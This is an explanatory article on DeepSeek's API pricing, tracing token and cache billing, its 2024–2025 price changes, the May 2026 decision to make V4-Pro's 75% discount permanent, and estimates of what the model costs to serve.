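# DeepSeek's permanent 75% price cut on V4-Pro, May 2026

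## How AI companies charge by the token, and DeepSeek's prices before V4

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. It trains large language models, publishes them for anyone to download, and sells access to them over the internet. On April 24, 2026, it released the V4 models, and it soon put the larger one, V4-Pro, on a temporary 75% discount. In late May it announced that the discount price would be permanent. That price lasted until August 17, 2026, when DeepSeek raised its rates and began charging more during busy hours.

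The cut came while most of the Chinese industry was raising prices. DeepSeek had already cut its prices several times since 2024, and had more than once withdrawn a low price.

### Tokens and the three rates

Businesses and programmers use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the model and get text back. The provider charges for text in both directions, measured in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* says that, as a rule of thumb, a token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. The ratio varies with the model and the language. DeepSeek's *Token & Token Usage* puts an English character at about 0.3 of a token and a Chinese character at about 0.6. Companies usually quote prices per million tokens, or roughly 750,000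 English words.

DeepSeek's price page, *Models & Pricing*, lists three rates for each model. One is for output, the tokens the model writes. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and DeepSeek charges the same rate for these as for the answer, according to Apidog's *Models & Pricing* (2025), a copy of the page from February 2025. The other two rates are for input, the text the customer sends. Input that DeepSeek must process from scratch is a "cache miss" and costs the ordinary rate. Input that it has already processed and stored is a "cache hit" and costs far less. In late May 2026, V4-Pro's cache-miss rate was 120 times its cache-hit rate.

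Other companies bill in much the same way. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens, $0.25 for cached input and $15 for output, according to the price table in Willison's *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano* (2026). Kimi, the API platform of the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, adds a fourth charge on its K3 models for writing text into the cache.

When a model reads a text, it computes intermediate results for every token, known as the KV cache, which it needs to continue the text. Storing these results on disk avoids computing them again. But each token's results depend on all the tokens before it, so they can be reused only if a new request begins exactly as an earlier one did. According to DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, if a customer sends A + B and then A + B + C, the second request hits the cache for A + B. If the second request is A + C instead, it misses the cache,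 but the system detects the shared opening and stores A separately, so a third request, A + D, will hit the cache for A. A programmer who puts the current time at the top of every prompt therefore pays the full rate for everything below it. DeepSeek does not guarantee cache hits, and it deletes unused cache entries, usually within hours or days.

### What a ten-step task costs

Caching matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, such as reading a file, editing it, running a test, reading the result and trying again. The model stores nothing between requests, so the agent's software has to resend the whole history at every step, and that history keeps growing.

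Suppose a coding agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and source code and takes ten steps. At each step the model writes 500 tokens, and a tool such as a test run returns another 1,500. The first request contains 20,000 tokens, the second 22,000 and the tenth 38,000. The ten requests add up to 290,000 tokens of input. The opening 20,000 tokens and nine tool results are new, for a total of 33,500. The other 256,500 are repeats, including the model's own earlier replies, which DeepSeek also stores. Output adds 5,000 tokens. If every repeated token is read from the cache, cached input makes up 87% of the tokens billed.

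Cached input makes up a smaller share of the cost than of the tokens, and that share depends on the prices. At DeepSeek's prices of autumn 2025 (0.2 yuan per million tokens for a cache hit, 2 for a miss and 3 for output), the whole task costs about 0.13 yuan, less than two US cents, and cached input accounts for 38% of that. With no cache discount, the same task would cost 0.60 yuan. Cached input accounts for more of the cost in longer tasks, because the total amount of resent text grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the same agent takes fifty steps, cached input reaches 97% of the tokens and 72% of the cost. A provider can therefore do a lot to attract agents by lowering the cache-hit price alone, and a comparison of two providers that leaves out this price can easily be wrong.

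### Open weights and other hosts

DeepSeek releases its models with open weights, meaning it publishes their parameters. Any company with suitable hardware can download these, run the models and sell access at a price it chooses. Google Cloud, for example, offered *DeepSeek-V3.1*, a 2025 model, on its own service a week after DeepSeek published it.

Such hosts may charge less than DeepSeek or much more, and the inference company Doubleword has done both. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists the larger model at $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output, exactly four times DeepSeek's price of late May 2026. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists the smaller model at $0.09 and $0.18, about a third below the $0.14 and $0.28 that DeepSeek charged in May. But Doubleword charges $0.02 for cached input, compared with DeepSeek's $0.0028, so the ten-step task above costs about a third more on Doubleword.

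Open weights limit what DeepSeek can charge, because customers who find its price too high can get the same model from another host. They do not push the price down to a particular level, though, and a host that stores and retrieves old text less efficiently may be unable to match DeepSeek's price for agent work.

### The price war of 2024

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative hedge fund, and first became widely known in China for its low prices. In May 2024 it released a model called V2 at 2 yuan per million output tokens. Rivals began cutting their prices about a week later, according to *Igniting a price war in the Chinese large-scale model market!* (Zhao, 2024). *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its best Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens, which the company called 99% below the industry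 average. On May 21 Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan per million tokens to 0.5. Four hours later the search company Baidu made two of its lighter models free, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek followed the next day.

Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the startup 01.AI, said that his company would keep its prices and that price wars end in losses for all sides. Zheng (2024), in *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*, also quoted Fu Sheng, the head of the app developer Cheetah Mobile, who said the large companies could afford the cuts because they were using cheap models to win customers for their cloud businesses. Startups had no such business to fall back on, he said. Zhang Junlin, the head of research for new technologies at the social network Sina Weibo, thought the models had become so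 alike that once one company cut its prices, the others had to follow.

DeepSeek next cut prices on August 2, 2024, when it introduced the disk cache and the separate rate for cache hits. A million input tokens cost $0.14 on a miss and $0.014 on a hit. Hits were priced lower because DeepSeek did not have to process those tokens again. It calculated from past traffic that customers would save more than half on average without changing their software, and up to 90% if they arranged their prompts to suit the cache. DeepSeek credited V2's design, which uses multi-head latent attention to shrink the KV cache enough to make storage on cheap disks practical.

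### Discounts that ended

On December 26, 2024, DeepSeek replaced V2's successor with a much larger model, V3, and kept the old prices for 45 days. The release note from DeepSeek (2024) gave the end date and the later rates. TechNode (2025) reported promotional prices of 0.1 yuan for a cache hit, 1 for a miss and 2 for output. On February 9, 2025, these rose to 0.5, 2 and 8. The cost of the ten-step task more than tripled, from about 0.07 yuan to 0.24. The price of cached input rose fivefold, the largest proportional increase of the three.

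By then DeepSeek had more customers than it could serve. R1, the reasoning model it released on January 20, 2025, had made the company famous outside China. In early February DeepSeek stopped letting API customers top up their accounts because it was short of servers, and it allowed top-ups again only on February 25, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Announces Nighttime API Call Price Reduction, with Discounts Up to 75%*. The next day it introduced an off-peak discount to smooth out spikes in demand, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025). Between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time, V3 cost half its usual price and R1 a quarter, so both models cost 0.25 yuan for a cache hit, 1 for a miss and 4 for output, according to unwire.hk (2025). Those hours cover much of the working day in the Americas, so customers there could get the low rate without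 changing their habits. In Europe they fall mostly in the evening.

The off-peak discount lasted a little over six months. DeepSeek (2025) announced when it released V3.1 on August 21, 2025, that it would end the night rates and introduce new prices at 00:00 Beijing time on September 6. The new rates were 0.5 yuan for a cache hit, 4 for a miss and 12 for output, at all hours. Former R1 customers who worked by day now paid less. Customers who had used the night rate paid twice as much for a cache hit, four times as much for a miss and three times as much for output.

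These prices lasted just over three weeks. On September 29, 2025, DeepSeek released an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, and cut its API prices by more than half with immediate effect. Pandaily's *DeepSeek's New Release! API Costs Slashed by Over 50%* gives the new rates as 0.2, 2 and 3 yuan. In dollars, the output price fell 75%, from $1.68 to $0.42. DeepSeek (2025) attributed the lower cost to a method called sparse attention. In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every token before it, so long texts take a lot of computation. Sparse attention compares it with only a limited number of earlier tokens. According to technical report figures quoted in The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent*, the method made reading input about 3.5 times cheaper and writing output six to seven times cheaper at a length of 128,000 tokens. The new model scored about the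 same as the old one on benchmarks.

The table sets out the main rates in yuan per million tokens, with the cost of the ten-step task at each.

| From (Beijing time) | Model | Cache hit | Cache miss | Output | Ten-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2024 | V2, later V3 on promotion | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 0.07 |
| January 20, 2025 | R1 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 0.47 |
| February 9, 2025 | V3 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 0.24 |
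| February 26, 2025, nights only | V3 and R1 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 0.12 |
| September 6, 2025 | V3.1 | 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.32 |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 0.13 |

Even after the September cut, the task cost nearly twice what it had cost during the V3 promotion. DeepSeek had raised its prices twice in 2025, both times by ending a discount, and then lowered them when it had a model that was cheaper to run.

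DeepSeek broke no promises with these changes. The V3 promotion had a published end date, and customers on the night rate got two weeks' notice. On its price page, which Apidog copied in February 2025, DeepSeek reserved the right to adjust its prices and advised customers to check the page regularly. The same wording was still there in 2026, below the "permanent" rates for V4-Pro.

### Rising prices in early 2026

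While DeepSeek priced V3.2 low, several Chinese rivals stopped competing on price. Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun, all startups that build their own models, each raised some API prices during 2025, according to TrendForce's *Rising Costs and Demand Drive China's LLM Price Jump* (2026).

Zhipu then raised its prices the most. The company, a Tsinghua University spin-off that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, had been among those cutting prices in May 2024. On February 12, 2026, a day after launching its GLM-5 model, it raised the price of its subscription for programmers by at least 30% for new customers. It also raised its overseas API rates by 67% to 100%. It increased API prices again in mid-March, after releasing GLM-5-Turbo, a version for agents. On March 31, chief executive Zhang Peng told reporters that the company had raised its API prices by 83% over the first quarter while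 request volume grew by 400%, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters.

Demand grew fivefold despite an 83% price rise, which suggests that customers wanted the new model more than a low price, and Zhipu said it was short of computing power to serve them. Zhipu also had a financial reason to raise prices. Dolphin Research's *Zhipu* (2026), an investor commentary, estimates that the company's gross margin on API sales had been close to zero and reached only 22% in the second half of 2025. That margin excludes the cost of training models, and the company as a whole lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025.

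Far richer companies also raised their prices. By August 2026, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Baidu's cloud business had all charged more for AI that year, The Standard reported. It cited a Morgan Stanley survey of official prices at eight Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. The average price of output rose 80%, from 12.2 yuan per million tokens in the first quarter of 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026. The average price of input rose 48%, to 4.9 yuan.

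OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, at slightly higher prices than its GPT-5.2 models and with a surcharge for requests of more than 272,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing GPT‑5.4*). OpenAI charged $15 per million output tokens, about 36 times the $0.42 that DeepSeek had set for V3.2-Exp the previous autumn.

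## From launch price to permanent price, April 24 to May 31, 2026

DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, as a preview of two open-weight models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, according to DeepSeek (2026). V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both can take in a million tokens at once. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, thought V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model so far, at more than twice the size of DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2.

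V4-Pro cost 1 yuan per million tokens for cached input, 12 for uncached input and 24 for output. V4-Flash cost 0.2, 1 and 2 yuan. Compared with DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp rates from the previous September, V4-Flash cost the same for cached input, half as much for uncached input and a third less for output, while V4-Pro cost five, six and eight times as much.

DeepSeek redirected its two older model names, which existing customers' software already used, to V4-Flash. Unchanged software therefore became a little cheaper to run, and customers paid V4-Pro's higher rates only after changing the model name.

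### Two cuts in one weekend

The launch price of V4-Pro lasted about a day. On Saturday, April 25, DeepSeek announced a temporary 75% discount, written in Chinese as 2.5折 because the customer pays 25% of the price. The discount lowered V4-Pro's price to 0.25 yuan for a cache hit, 3 yuan for a cache miss and 6 yuan for output, according to 鄭's *DeepSeek發佈最新模型 推限時2.5折搶客 同業MiniMax再挫一成*, a report on the Hong Kong news site HK01. It did not apply to V4-Flash.

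On Sunday evening DeepSeek cut the cache-hit price across its whole API to a tenth of its previous level, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek-V4-Pro限時減價優惠延長至5月底* (2026) reported. V4-Flash's price fell from 0.2 yuan to 0.02. V4-Pro's undiscounted price fell from 1 yuan to 0.1, and because the 75% discount still applied, customers paid 0.025. Some accounts put the two cuts in the opposite order, but the final price is the same.

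The discount had an end date, but the cache cut did not, and Parameter, a news site, described the cache cut as permanent at the time. After that Sunday, V4-Pro's list price, before the discount, was 0.1, 12 and 24 yuan. No customer paid DeepSeek that price that spring, because the discount was already running when DeepSeek set the list price, and DeepSeek never let the discount lapse.

Shares in two rival companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, each fell by about a tenth on April 24 in reaction to the launch. When 鄭's report appeared on Monday, April 27, the first trading day after the two cuts, MiniMax had fallen by more than 11% further and Zhipu by more than 3%.

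DeepSeek first set the discount to end on May 5 at 15:59 UTC, which is 23:59 in Beijing. Because that is a minute before midnight, some Chinese reports give the date as May 6. By April 28 DeepSeek had moved the deadline to 23:59 on May 31, extending the offer from 11 days to 37. It made the change by editing its API documentation, and mainland Chinese reports cited by etnet said it did so "quietly."

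### The announcement of May 22 or 23

DeepSeek announced that it would keep the low price in a footnote on its price page and a post on X. In the English footnote, DeepSeek wrote that V4-Pro's price would be "officially adjusted to 1/4 of the original price" once the promotion ended on May 31. The thread *DeepSeek makes the V4 Pro price discount permanent*, on the programmers' forum Hacker News, preserves the footnote.

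News reports disagree about the date of the statement. Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) dates it to Friday, May 22, as does Zhang's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*, written for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Reuters reported a statement made on Saturday, May 23 (Sultan and Baptista, 2026, *China's DeepSeek makes permanent 75% cut in V4-Pro AI model prices*).

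Both May 22 and May 23 are defensible dates for the announcement because DeepSeek made it around midnight in Beijing. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID, and the ID of DeepSeek's post corresponds to 16:01 UTC on May 22, which was 12:01 p.m. on Friday in New York and 12:01 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. The Hacker News thread is timestamped 3:59 p.m., apparently also UTC, so the footnote seems to have gone up on the price page a few minutes before the post, while it was still Friday in Beijing.

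Customers' bills did not change that night. Cheng (2026), in *DeepSeek to maintain steep discounts*, a report for the state-owned newspaper China Daily, wrote that the cost of cached input "will fall" to 0.025 yuan, but customers had been paying that price since April 26. Zhang's wording, that the price "will stay" there, is more accurate. DeepSeek had cancelled a fourfold increase that would have taken effect at the start of June. The cancellation still mattered a great deal to a business deciding in May whether to build a product on V4-Pro, because until then the business had to plan for the list price.

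### The three prices compared

The table gives V4-Pro's prices per million tokens. "Launch" is the April 24 price, "list" is the undiscounted price after the April 26 cache price cut, and "May" is the official price from the end of the promotion.

| | Launch, yuan | List, yuan | May, yuan | Launch, dollars | List, dollars | May, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache hit | 1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 0.003625 |
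| Cache miss | 12 | 12 | 3 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0.435 |
| Output | 24 | 24 | 6 | 3.48 | 3.48 | 0.87 |

Every rate fell by 75% from the list price to the May price. Reuters made this comparison when it reported that DeepSeek had cut its charges from between 0.1 and 24 yuan to between 0.025 and 6 yuan. The earlier minimum of 0.1 yuan already includes April's cache cut.

Measured from launch day instead, the price of cached input fell 97.5%, from 1 yuan to 0.025. That figure is also correct, but it combines both cuts and applies only to cached input. It appeared again in a June 2 headline about Tencent Cloud, listed among the related articles in 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek官宣调整flash系列模型定价* (2026). Tencent Cloud, which sells access to the V4 models on its own servers, had lowered its prices for them by up to 97.5%. The match suggests that Tencent had kept DeepSeek's launch rates until then and adopted both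 cuts at once.

Some reports mixed the two cuts together. The Tech Portal's *China’s DeepSeek permanently cuts prices of flagship V4-Pro AI model by 75%* (2026) described the tenfold cut in the cached input price as part of the May decision, but gave 0.1 yuan as the bottom of the old price range, a figure that already included that cut. A reader who applied both cuts to 0.1 yuan would get a price ten times too low.

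The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75% and slashes API cache costs* (2026) contains a larger error. It lists V4-Pro's full input price as $0.145 per million tokens and the discounted price as about $0.036, but those were the launch-day rates for cached input only. New input cost $1.74 at full price, 12 times as much. By the time the article appeared on April 27, the cached rate had also fallen to a tenth of the figure it gave.

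Dollar figures in news reports vary slightly because some journalists convert the yuan price at an exchange rate, while DeepSeek sets its own dollar prices. These work out at 14.5 cents per yuan for every V4-Pro price. Reuters converted 6 yuan to about $0.83, for example, but DeepSeek charged customers $0.87 if they paid in dollars. Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* took its figures from the dollar price page, so they match the table.

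### What DeepSeek meant by "officially"

Nearly every headline about the announcement uses the word "permanent", but DeepSeek's English footnote does not, and its Chinese text does not seem to either. In *DeepSeek 旗艦級模型 降價75%*, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gives DeepSeek's wording as 正式調整為原定價的1/4, or "formally adjusted to 1/4 of the originally set price". The word 永久 ("permanent") appears only in the site's own sentences, where it explains that the discount will in effect be kept for good. *DeepSeek V4-Pro API永久降價75%後 登全球AI模型性價比榜首*, on the same site, likewise says the change "amounts to" keeping the discount permanently.

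正式 is the ordinary Chinese word for "official" or "regular", as opposed to provisional. DeepSeek was announcing that a promotional price would become the regular one. "Permanent" is a fair word for a headline because the new price, unlike the promotional price, had no end date. But DeepSeek could still change it, as it had changed its regular prices before.

The "original price" in the footnote is also ambiguous. It must mean the list price after the April cache cut and before the discount, because DeepSeek charged 0.025 yuan for cached input, a quarter of that price. A quarter of the launch price would have been 0.25 yuan. The two readings differ only for cached input, one of the three rates.

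By early June DeepSeek had removed the footnote, and its price page listed the May rates as V4-Pro's ordinary prices. On the same page, DeepSeek kept its usual clause reserving the right to adjust prices and recommended that customers top up their accounts according to their actual usage. The page gave customers no grounds to expect the rates to last for any particular time. They were V4-Pro's regular prices for 11 weeks, until DeepSeek raised them on August 17.

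### What the cuts did to a bill

Suppose a company uses V4-Pro for a day of programming work. It sends 10 million input tokens, of which 9 million are already in the cache, and the model writes 200,000 tokens of output. With tokens counted in millions and prices in yuan, the sums are:

- Launch price: 9 × 1 + 1 × 12 + 0.2 × 24 = 9 + 12 + 4.8 = 25.8
- List price: 9 × 0.1 + 1 × 12 + 0.2 × 24 = 0.9 + 12 + 4.8 = 17.7
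- May price: 9 × 0.025 + 1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 0.225 + 3 + 1.2 = 4.425

At DeepSeek's dollar prices, the same day's work costs $3.74 at the launch price, $2.57 at the list price and $0.64 at the May price. The May bill is 75% below the list-price bill and 83% below the launch bill. Without the May 22 announcement, the company's bill would have risen from 4.425 yuan to 17.7 yuan at the start of June.

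A customer who ran this work every day from the launch would have paid 25.8 yuan on Friday, 6.45 after Saturday's discount and 4.425 after Sunday's cache cut. Most of the saving came from the discount. The cache cut took off only about 2 yuan because the discount had already reduced the cached rate to 0.25. If the discount had ended on schedule, the cache cut would have saved 8.1 yuan a day, the difference between the launch bill and the list bill.

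The cuts also reduced the cached tokens' share of the bill from 35% at the launch price to 5% at the May price, although these 9 million tokens were still 88% of all the tokens billed. About two thirds of the May bill came from the one million new input tokens, and most of the rest came from output.

As a result, using the cache well saved customers a larger share of their bill. New input cost 12 times as much as cached input at launch and 120 times as much in May. If only 8 million of the 10 million tokens hit the cache, the launch bill rises by 43%, to 36.8 yuan, and the May bill by 67%, to 7.4 yuan. If practically nothing hits the cache, the day's work costs 31.2 yuan at the May price, seven times as much as it needs to. In absolute terms, missing the cache was far more expensive at launch, when the same work would have cost 124.8 yuan.

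The total savings were smaller than some coverage implied. The Tech Portal wrote that companies processing billions of tokens a month could save millions of dollars a year. With the mix of tokens in this example, the cut from the list price to the May price saves about $1.92 on 10.2 million tokens, or roughly $2,300 a year for a company that uses a billion tokens a month. Even if all billion tokens were output, the most expensive kind, the company would save about $31,000 a year. To save a million dollars a year with the same mix, a company would have to process more than 400 billion tokens a month.

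The May price looks less striking beside DeepSeek's earlier prices. At the September 2025 rates (0.2, 2 and 3 yuan), the same day's work on V3.2-Exp cost 4.4 yuan, almost exactly what it cost on V4-Pro in May. The ten-step agent task from the previous section similarly cost 0.13 yuan on V3.2-Exp and 0.14 on V4-Pro. These figures are based on both models using the same number of tokens, but one may reason at greater length than the other.

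The discount brought DeepSeek's new flagship down to about the price of its old one for customers whose usage is mostly repeated text. Others paid more than before. One million uncached input tokens and 200,000 output tokens cost 2.6 yuan on V3.2-Exp and 4.2 yuan on V4-Pro at the May price, about 60% more.

### V4-Pro against V4-Flash

The 75% discount applied only to V4-Pro, so it also narrowed the price gap between DeepSeek's two models. At launch, V4-Pro cost 12 times as much as V4-Flash for new input and for output, which DeepSeek attributed to a shortage of high-end computing capacity. From April 25 it cost three times as much. For cached input, the ratio fell from 5 to 1.25, because both models got the tenfold cut but only V4-Pro got the discount. In dollars the main ratios are slightly higher, about 12.4 and 3.1, because DeepSeek's dollar prices work out at 14 cents per yuan for V4-Flash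 and 14.5 for V4-Pro.

V4-Pro uses about 3.8 times as many parameters per token as V4-Flash. This ratio is only a rough guide to the difference in computing work, but it suggests that V4-Pro's launch price included a large premium over V4-Flash's beyond what the extra computing would explain, and that the May price included little or none.

The narrower gap mattered because the two models were close substitutes for some work. In its launch notes, DeepSeek described V4-Flash as equal to V4-Pro on simple agent tasks and close to it in reasoning. At launch, the day of programming work above would have cost 3.2 yuan on V4-Flash and 25.8 on V4-Pro, so a customer could run V4-Flash eight times for the price of one V4-Pro run. After the April cuts, the same work cost 1.58 yuan on V4-Flash and 4.425 on V4-Pro, so one V4-Pro run cost less than three V4-Flash runs. This made V4-Pro much easier to justify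 when V4-Flash might fail and have to try again.

Despite the price cut, DeepSeek still limited V4-Pro to 500 simultaneous requests in early June, compared with 2,500 for the smaller V4-Flash, according to its price page. Both models' rates stayed the same until the summer's price changes. When DeepSeek replaced the preview of V4-Pro with a finished version on August 13, the price page still listed 0.025, 3 and 6 yuan for V4-Pro and 0.02, 1 and 2 for V4-Flash, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek V4 Pro正式版API更新* (2026).

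## What V4-Pro costs to serve, and how DeepSeek sets its prices

At the May price, DeepSeek probably earned more from V4-Pro than it spent on the chips that ran it, at least when it kept those chips busy and delivered text at a moderate speed. The company has not published V4-Pro's running costs, so the evidence comes from the model's design, figures DeepSeek released for older models in 2025, outside benchmarks, and a leaked talk in which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors how he sets prices. None of these figures includes training costs.

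### A large model that does little work per token

V4-Pro uses only about 3% of its 1.6 trillion parameters on any one token, because most of them are in small networks called experts and each token uses only a small fraction of the experts. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 61 layers, which process each token in turn. Each layer has 384 experts, of which six work on a given token, plus one more that works on every token. Based on the dimensions in the report, the experts hold about 1.55 trillion of the parameters.

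This design saves computation but not memory. DeepSeek has to keep every expert loaded, because the next token may need any of them. Even stored at four bits per parameter, the experts take up nearly 800 gigabytes, too much for a single chip. DeepSeek therefore spreads them over many chips, which have to pass data to one another. It wrote software that moves the data for one group of experts while the chips compute another, and measured it at 1.5 to 1.73 times the speed of good software without this overlap.

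The chips also have to read the parameters from memory at each step, and one read can serve many customers' requests at once. A busy service can therefore produce tokens much more cheaply than a quiet one.

### Compressing what the model has already read

The parameters account for most of the computation in short texts, but attention accounts for more of it in long ones. The KV cache also grows with the text, because every layer stores an entry for each earlier token. V4-Pro merges these entries to reduce both attention computation and cache size, and its layers alternate between two ways of merging them.

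Compressed sparse attention merges every 4 tokens into one entry. An indexer, a small component that uses little compute, then scores the merged entries for relevance to the new token, and the model reads only the 1,024 highest-scoring ones. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry, and the model reads all of these entries. In both kinds of layer, the model also reads the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most.

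With ordinary attention, the model would compare each new token in a million-token text with a million entries in every layer. In V4-Pro, a layer with compressed sparse attention has 250,000 entries. The indexer scores them all at low precision, and the model reads 1,152, including the 128 recent ones. A layer with heavily compressed attention has about 7,800 entries, and the model reads them all.

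At that length, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its KV cache. V3.2 already used sparse attention, but it did not merge entries. Engineers at vLLM, an open-source project that many companies use to run models, estimate that merging cuts memory use by a factor of 4 to 128. They estimate that V4 halves it again by storing one shared vector where ordinary attention stores two.

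Few requests are a million tokens long, and V4-Pro saves less computation on shorter ones. It uses 49 billion parameters per token, up from 37 billion in V3.2, so it probably needs more computation than V3.2 to answer a short question. The new design mostly benefits long agent sessions.

### Why cached input costs almost nothing

When a request hits the cache, DeepSeek pays mainly to store and move the cached data, so the cost depends on the size of the cache. According to the technical report, V4's cache for a million tokens is about 2% of the size that a common attention design would need. In a model with 61 layers, the common design would need about 250 kilobytes per token, or 250 gigabytes for a million tokens. V4-Pro's cache would then be about 5 gigabytes and V3.2's about 50.

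A fast solid-state drive can read the 5 gigabytes that hold a million cached tokens in a second or two. At the May price, DeepSeek charged about a third of a US cent for those tokens, so a drive in constant use would bring in roughly $150 to $300 a day. Processing a million tokens from scratch takes about 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations for the parameters alone, or 100 seconds on a chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second.

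A cache hit still requires some computation. Storing the uncompressed entries for recent tokens at every point in a text would take about eight times as much space as storing all the merged entries. DeepSeek can store all the uncompressed entries, store them at intervals, or store none and recompute them at each hit, which for V4-Pro means reprocessing about 7,800 tokens. It chooses based on the kind of service it is running.

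At launch, cached input on V4-Pro cost five times as much as on V3.2, even though V4-Pro's cache is smaller. The May price is an eighth of V3.2's, close to the tenfold reduction in cache size. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model, released that September, in which DeepSeek compressed the cache further.

### The 545% margin of 2025

DeepSeek has detailed its serving costs only once, for V3 and R1. On March 1, 2025, it posted a system overview on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and reported a theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545%, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*.

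In the 24 hours the figures covered, customers sent 608 billion tokens, of which 342 billion were already in the disk cache, and the models generated 168 billion. This took an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour.

- Cost: 226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072
- Revenue, with every token billed at R1's daytime price: $562,027
- Margin: (562,027 − 87,072) ÷ 87,072 = 545%

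DeepSeek calculated the margin as a share of cost. As a share of revenue, the more usual measure, it is about 85%.

DeepSeek did not collect that revenue, because many of the tokens went to people using its free website and app, V3 cost less than R1, and customers paid less at night. The company itself warned that actual revenue was much lower, as The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* reported. The cost figure was also incomplete, because it covered only the chips that answered requests, not research, training or staff. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) praised DeepSeek's openness but stressed that the profit was only potential. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* (August 2026) nevertheless describes the $562,027 as money that R1's API earned.

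The same figures allow a rough check of the May price. DeepSeek also disclosed that one server processed about 73,700 input tokens a second, or generated about 14,800 output tokens. At $16 an hour per server, a million output tokens cost about $0.30, and a million uncached input tokens cost about $0.14 if cached tokens cost nothing. V4-Pro's May rates of $0.87 for output and $0.435 for uncached input are about three times as high.

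At those May rates, the whole day's traffic would have brought in about $263,000, three times the rent. If V4-Pro needs a third more computation per token than the 2025 models, in proportion to its active parameters, revenue would be about 2.3 times the rent. That is enough to cover some free use and idle time, even on chips that were no longer new in 2025.

### What outside benchmarks suggest

The research firm SemiAnalysis runs V4-Pro on different chips and estimates the cost per token from the measured speed and the hourly cost of a chip to a very large cloud company that owns it. In its basic test, a user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. At the May price, with no cache hits, DeepSeek charged $0.00435 for such a request, or $0.48 per million tokens of input and output combined.

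Producing those million tokens cost about $0.30 on Nvidia's B200 chips, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*, which draws on runs from June to August 2026. The Context's *DeepSeek V4* (June 10, 2026) reported a SemiAnalysis figure of $0.156 for the newer GB300 at the same speed. The article describes this as the cost per million output tokens, but SemiAnalysis usually divides the cost by all tokens, and the table below assumes it did so here. If the figure refers to output alone, the margin is far larger.

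Costs rise steeply when each user gets text faster, because a chip then serves fewer users at once. At 200 tokens a second per user, the basic test costs $1.41 to $5.92 per million tokens, depending on the chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives a range of $0.057 to $0.989, depending on speed, for the August version of V4-Pro on two of Nvidia's large systems.

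Agent sessions cost much less per token to serve because they repeat so much text. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives a cost of $0.008 per million tokens on the GB300 at 103 tokens a second per user. DeepSeek also earned less per token on these sessions. At the May price, the ten-step coding task described earlier would have brought in about $0.067 per million tokens.

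| Test | Chip | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens | Revenue at May price | Revenue ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | B200 | 50 | $0.30 | $0.48 | 1.6 |
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | GB300 | 50 | $0.156 | $0.48 | 3.1 |
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | B300 | 200 | $1.41 | $0.48 | 0.3 |
| Agent session | GB300 | 103 | $0.008 | $0.067 | 8.4 |
| Agent session | GB300 | 168 | $0.029 | $0.067 | 2.3 |
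| Agent session | GB300 | 234 | $0.11 | $0.067 | 0.6 |

The agent rows are the least certain, because the revenue comes from the ten-step example and the cost from SemiAnalysis's recorded sessions, which may reuse more or less text than the example does. With fifty steps instead of ten, revenue falls to about $0.02 per million tokens. That is still more than twice the cost at 103 tokens a second, but less than the cost at 168.

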